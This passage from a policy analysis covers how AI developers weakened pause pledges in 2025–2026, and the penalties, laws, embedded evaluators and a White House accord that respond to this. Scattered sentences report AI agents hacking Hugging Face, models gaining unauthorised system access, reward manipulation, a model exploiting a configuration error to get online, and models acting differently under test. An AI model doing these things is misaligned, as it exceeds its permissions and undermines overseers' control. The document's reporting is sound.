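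Even Anthropic's limits allow many military uses. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

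Anthropic removed its pause pledge in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's demand. A company can evidently give up one promise while keeping another despite heavy losses, so it has no single threshold for all its safety commitments. Without the government's action, the bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would have done Anthropic little harm, whereas the pause pledge could have stopped its main business.

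### Training pauses after the retreats

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the reports of its pause and gives two reasons for it: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, could be critically dangerous in cybersecurity.

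For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, but it did not stop all training. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

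| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 14 August | Anthropic argues that its safeguards make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses its two-week pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training for several weeks |
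| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra has reached the critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra with stronger safeguards |

OpenAI wrote that the work involved in the pause had been very expensive and had delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. OpenAI accepted the expense and delays after all four companies had weakened their pause pledges. This would be unexpected if each retreat simply made the next company less careful.

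The episode was also the first real test of OpenAI's promise to halt development at the critical level. The company slowed down and strengthened its safeguards before releasing the model, as the promise intended. But some work on Astra continued throughout, and OpenAI was defining safeguards while already developing a model that might need them. OpenAI had expected in its 2025 framework to update the policy before any model reached the critical level, but it announced the coming revision eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached it.

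Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the events as a contest in which OpenAI gave way days after Anthropic had refused to. But Anthropic had probably begun its own pause before OpenAI's announcement, since it disclosed the pause on 31 August and the pause had lasted several weeks by the time the company resumed most of the work. Rivals and outsiders saw the companies act one after the other, but both may have been pausing at the same time.

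Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does contain evidence that one developer influenced another. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests in July, and Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The episode was close to the one-company shock that can reveal influence, and the influence led to more caution. However, it worked through information, because the disclosure alerted Anthropic to a danger in its own work.

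Anthropic had also restrained itself before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing the model was learning to manipulate its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. The April measures came less than two months after it dropped its pause pledge.

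Staff may have contributed to the summer's pauses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Employees who care about safety raise *b* in the threshold formula, and they can do so whatever rivals decide.

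The pauses were short and partial, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc decisions". OpenAI soon paused again, halting training on its strongest models after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) describes the offline training environments the company built before resuming.

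### Erosion of one kind of promise

The companies changed their pause pledges over more than sixteen months, with more than ten months between the last two changes, so the record does not show a sudden collapse. Each company moved away from an unconditional promise to stop, usually by adding a condition, and only Anthropic removed its pledge outright.

Other commitments held or grew stronger over the same period. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the company's April 2026 framework set a higher standard of security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but that its section on governance was thin. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework explaining how its practices meet California's safety law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The Future of Life Institute found that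 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

AI developers therefore weakened their commitments gradually and selectively. They weakened the promise to stop on their own, which could burden them the most, while they expanded testing and disclosure, which were less burdensome and which laws increasingly require. This pattern is more consistent with separate decisions than with imitation, although the laws put pressure on all the companies and the companies clearly learn from one another's documents.

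A sample of four companies supports only limited conclusions. They could have retreated in only 24 possible orders, and several of these can fit the record, depending on which change an observer counts as each company's defection. The companies also share customers, regulators and a labour market, and their models reach dangerous capabilities at similar times, so their decisions would be correlated even if none of them responded to the others. A slow erosion could also be the start of a cascade that has not yet reached its critical mass.

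Internal records of what executives discussed before each change could provide better evidence. So could a public case in which a company dropped a promise soon after a rival did, with no new law, government contract or dangerous model of its own to explain the timing. None of the changes in the two tables fits that description.

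## What could stop a collapse or restore commitments

The leading developers weakened their pause pledges one at a time over more than a year, which has left governments and companies time to respond. The threshold formula can help identify where they could intervene. Penalties make defection less attractive, laws can forbid some kinds of defection, and inspections change what rivals know about one another. If a promise takes effect only after enough companies have signed it, no company has to risk going first.

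### Penalties for breaking a promise

Penalizing defection has the same effect as raising *b*, the benefit from keeping the promise. In the earlier example of ten developers, each lost 2 for every rival that defected, and three defections led to more, until eight developers had defected. A penalty of 2 raises every threshold by one. Three defections then lead to no more, because the next developer would defect only after seeing four. If regulators catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be 4 to have the same effect.

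*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models penalties that apply only to companies that have made a promise. Two companies race for a large prize. In each round, a company can work safely, at a cost, or unsafely, at no cost and, in the paper's main example, one and a half times as fast. A winner that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

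In that example, when the probability of disaster is below about 33%, the two companies earn more in total if both work unsafely. Above about 78%, safe work spreads without any help. Between these values, both would earn more if both worked safely, but unsafe work spreads.

In the model, each company can offer to commit to safe work before the race, and the agreement takes effect only if both offer. If one company then breaks the agreement, the other can slow the offender down but loses some of its own speed by doing so. The model has five strategies.

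| Strategy | Offers to commit | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Works safely under an agreement and unsafely without one, and punishes a partner that breaks the agreement |
| Non-punisher | Yes | Does the same but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always works unsafely |
| Independently safe company | No | Always works safely |

The companies belong to a population of 100. They tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally try one at random.

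Suppose the probability of disaster is 60%. Two safe companies then each earn about 51 units a round on average under Han and colleagues' formulas, and two unsafe ones each earn about 31. If only one is unsafe, it earns about 61 and the safe one earns less than 1. A company therefore gains by cheating unless someone punishes it. Punishers also work unsafely when they have no agreement, so a punisher and a company that openly takes risks each earn about 31. But two punishers each earn about 51, less the small cost of making the agreement, so other companies start to copy them.

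In Han and colleagues' model, companies that openly take risks prevail when disaster is unlikely, companies that punish broken safety promises prevail when it is moderately likely, and companies that choose safety independently prevail when it is very likely. By comparison, punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the company had promised to be safe, can suppress risk-taking even where the companies would gain from it.

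To work, punishment has to slow the cheat more than the punisher. In one example, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher can still win. In another, the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat and stops, and some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution avoids this problem and gives similar results, although a weaker penalty works less well in the middle range.

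The model includes only the companies' earnings, so a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's gains but harms nobody else. Including the public's losses would shrink the range in which unsafe work looks desirable. In the model, a punisher works unsafely whenever its rival refuses to commit. An AI developer that did this would put the public in more danger to deny its rival an advantage.

The restriction to two players matters more for tipping. In an industry of ten, a developer that slowed down to punish one cheat would fall behind the other eight. Han and colleagues expect races with more players to lead to the same broad conclusions, but they leave commitments among many players to future work. Their model therefore cannot show how many defectors a system that punishes broken promises could survive.

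AI developers also have no direct way to slow a rival down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the offender's public reputation, or using contracts to make promises enforceable. Lawsuits over accidents can also penalize developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Such a lawsuit punishes a company for causing harm, whether or not the company had promised to prevent it, so it encourages caution but gives the company no particular reason to keep its promises.

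### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union now legally require some of what developers used to promise voluntarily. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

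| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must a company follow its own policy?** | Yes | Yes | Signatories agree to, and the AI Act separately requires them to assess and reduce severe risks |
| **May it rewrite the policy?** | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it records its reasons and gives the new version to the EU's AI Office |
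| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European penalty of 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Act also sets a minimum standard, so a developer that weakened its policy until it no longer dealt with severe risks could break the law even if it followed the new policy perfectly. California's law has no such minimum, because it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

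These laws deal with some kinds of defection better than others. Large developers must now publish a policy and follow it. They must also give reasons for rewriting it, which makes silent changes risky, but they may still withdraw a promise openly. They can also still reinterpret a promise, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. The laws may even encourage vague wording, because a regulator can prove a breach of a numerical limit more easily than a breach of a promise to use good judgement.

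Anthropic's two policies show how much can remain outside the law. The thinner one, the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for California, covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and the danger that models sabotage human control. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy does not violate Anthropic's legal duty to follow that framework. But California also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could still break the law by claiming to keep a promise that it was breaking.

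Even if the pause pledge had been in the legal document, Anthropic could have removed it in February 2026 as long as it published its reasons, which it did anyway. Keeping the pledge out of that document matters more for quiet breaches, which the law would punish only if the pledge were included.

Stronger penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer gains 3 in public trust from a strict promise but thinks there is a 20% chance of having to break it later. If the penalty is 10, the expected penalty is 2, which is less than the gain, so the promise is worth making. If the penalty is 20, the expected penalty is 4, and the developer is better off not making the promise. A law can avoid this only if it requires the safeguard itself, not just compliance with whatever companies have written.

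The state laws could also lose their force if Congress overrides them (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. According to Duball, Congress was still deadlocked on AI legislation at the end of September 2026. Trump opposed new federal rules, and states were still passing their own, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots. A federal law that overrode the state laws without replacing their requirements would be a common shock, making the policies voluntary again for every developer at once.

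### Assessors inside the companies

Inspection can prevent a cascade that begins with a mistaken belief. In the coordination game described at the beginning, a developer keeps its promise only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the rival is careful but cannot prove it, the developer may defect unnecessarily.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before release, or behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which testing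 the model alone cannot reveal.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what its rivals did, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would follow.

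Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave this access to a six-member team from METR. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot block them but can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

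When this arrangement produced its first results, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic and disclose that the company had removed most of the evidence behind them. Rivals therefore learned what an independent group thought without learning how to build more powerful models. This partly solves the problem that a safety test usually reveals a model's capabilities. But rivals have to trust METR's judgement, because they cannot check most of its evidence.

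OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

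MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found these terms much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. He hoped it would lead to something stronger. Anthropic's example did influence OpenAI, but OpenAI adopted a weaker version of the commitment.

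Even good assessors may not answer the question that matters most to a competitor, because they mainly study how dangerous a company's models are and how well it controls them, rather than whether it keeps every promise in its safety policy. A short pilot can also end before a company faces a difficult decision. But METR now works inside both companies, so it could compare them in a way that neither could alone.

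Such comparisons could make conditional promises more useful. In the earlier example with four careful competitors, Anthropic's promise to match them had only a 27% chance of applying, partly because Anthropic could confirm each one's precautions only 80% of the time. If assessors helped it confirm them 95% of the time, the chance would rise to about 53%.

### Promises that wait for other signatories

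A company may be willing to keep a promise alongside its rivals but unwilling to go first. Under a minimum-participation rule, a promise takes effect only once a set number of companies have signed it, so a company can sign early without being bound unless enough others join. Han and colleagues' agreements apply this rule to two companies, neither of which has to work safely unless both have offered to.

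The right minimum number of signatories depends on how many defectors the developers can tolerate. In the example of ten developers, the least tolerant will keep a promise only if no more than two rivals are outside it. If the promise takes effect only once eight have signed, the least tolerant developers can sign without being bound while three or more rivals stay out.

Some international treaties take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify it in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004. An agreement among AI developers would face the same difficulty if its threshold were based on market share, because a large developer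 could block it. If it counted companies equally instead, enough small firms could bring it into force while the leaders stayed out.

The rule works best when companies want to match one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would prefer to stay outside while the others sign. Requiring every company to sign would remove that option but would let any one of them block the agreement. The agreement must also specify what happens when a company leaves. If it lapses when membership falls below eight, one departure from a group of eight releases the other seven, much as Anthropic's Appendix A releases Anthropic when one close competitor is careless.

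Antitrust law is a further obstacle, as it was for the insurers that left their climate alliance. Competitors can usually defend a shared safety test more easily than an agreement to delay products, which limits what customers can buy. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. An agreement that delayed training until enough rivals had also agreed to delay would invite a similar challenge unless Congress exempted it or a law imposed the delay.

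According to ABC News, Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of precautions a company takes alone, but competitors might still need an exemption to agree on a pace of development. Amodei wanted the US government to help the leading companies coordinate.

### Returning after a collapse

Recovery can require far more cooperation than prevention, because enough developers have to return to bring the number of defectors back below the critical mass. In the example of ten developers, persuading one of the first three to stay would have prevented the other five from leaving. After the collapse, a developer that returned alone would soon leave again.

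Suppose the original reasons for leaving have disappeared and the four most tolerant defectors, with thresholds of 4, 5, 6 and 7, return together. Four developers are still outside, so the one with a threshold of 4 leaves again. That drives out the one with a threshold of 5, and soon all eight are outside. If five return together, the result depends on who reacts first. If six return, the two remaining defectors are too few to drive anyone away, and each sees only one other defector, so both have reason to return too.

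The two holdouts and six returning developers make eight, so a promise that took effect only once eight developers had signed could bring about this recovery without asking anyone to return alone. In practice, the companies would also have to convince one another that they would keep a promise they had abandoned once. They might need to rebuild safety teams and delay products that customers had come to expect.

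Commitments can also spread. Anthropic was the only company with a published safety policy in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. Companies borrowed ideas from earlier policies, so imitation probably helped. But the Seoul deadline also pushed companies to publish, and writing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. The growth from one to twelve is therefore weak evidence that a pause pledge could spread similarly.

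The chief executives' September 2026 calls for a slowdown are a better comparison with the tipping experiments. ABC News reports that the calls followed a warning about the dangers of AI from an Anthropic researcher who had resigned. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, a poll of players' preferences led most groups to change even though their payoffs stayed the same. The executives' statements could have had a similar effect by showing each company that its rivals also wanted to slow down.

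The statements did not remove the reasons for racing. The companies still competed with one another and with China. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had postponed its own sale for the year while it worked on safety. Players in the experiment could also change course just by choosing green, but the executives had not agreed on how much to slow down or how to verify that companies had done so.

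### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after those calls, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration now uses for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should:

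- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to computer systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but the companies commit to them either way. Each company's promise therefore holds even if its rivals break theirs.

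The accord contains no pause pledge and no limit on the pace of development, although the leaders of several signatories had just called for a slowdown. It restores commitments to testing and oversight, which had largely survived, but omits the promise developers had weakened most. Its requirements are mostly internal and the companies did not agree to delay any products, which may reduce the antitrust risk.

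The accord carries no penalty for a company that breaks it. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A moral obligation can still raise *b* in the threshold formula if customers, staff or officials would punish a breach.

The federal government has since applied some pressure. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by officials including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission also enforces antitrust law, so its chairman's involvement may reassure companies that want to discuss common standards, though it does not exempt them from that law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until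 mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. The group warned companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents and began work on a reporting system, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the six companies agreed to the dates below, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

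| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

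These dates make some lapses easier to notice, such as a company's failure to hire an auditor by the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outside assessors, so the other four probably have more to do to meet the deadline. But no date applies to the auditors' findings, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it little access.

Companies that promised more than a common minimum can also use it to justify doing less. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. He thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the accord, which requires only an independent evaluator and does not specify how much that evaluator may see.
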